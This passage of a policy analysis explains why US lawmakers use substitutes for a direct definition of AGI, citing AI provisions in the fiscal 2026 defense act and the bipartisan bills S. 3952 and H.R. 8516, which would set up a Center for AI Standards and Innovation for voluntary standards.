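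Drafters also choose substitutes because they need votes. CSET reports that most of the AI provisions Congress has passed are in the annual defense acts, which legislators treat as must-pass bills. The fiscal 2026 act contains 37 sections on AI. A direct definition of AGI may be less likely than a substitute to survive negotiations over a bill that large. Section 1535 fits this pattern, but a single case can't establish it.

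Bills meant to win support from both parties also tend to place fewer demands on companies. S. 3952 has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors, and H.R. 8516 comes from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. Each would establish a Center for AI Standards and Innovation to help develop voluntary standards. Because the standards are voluntary, the drafters don't need a threshold that separates regulated models from the rest. H.R. 8516 would let the center research "common definitions" of reliability, security and safety, which matter for an ordinary chatbot as well as for AGI.
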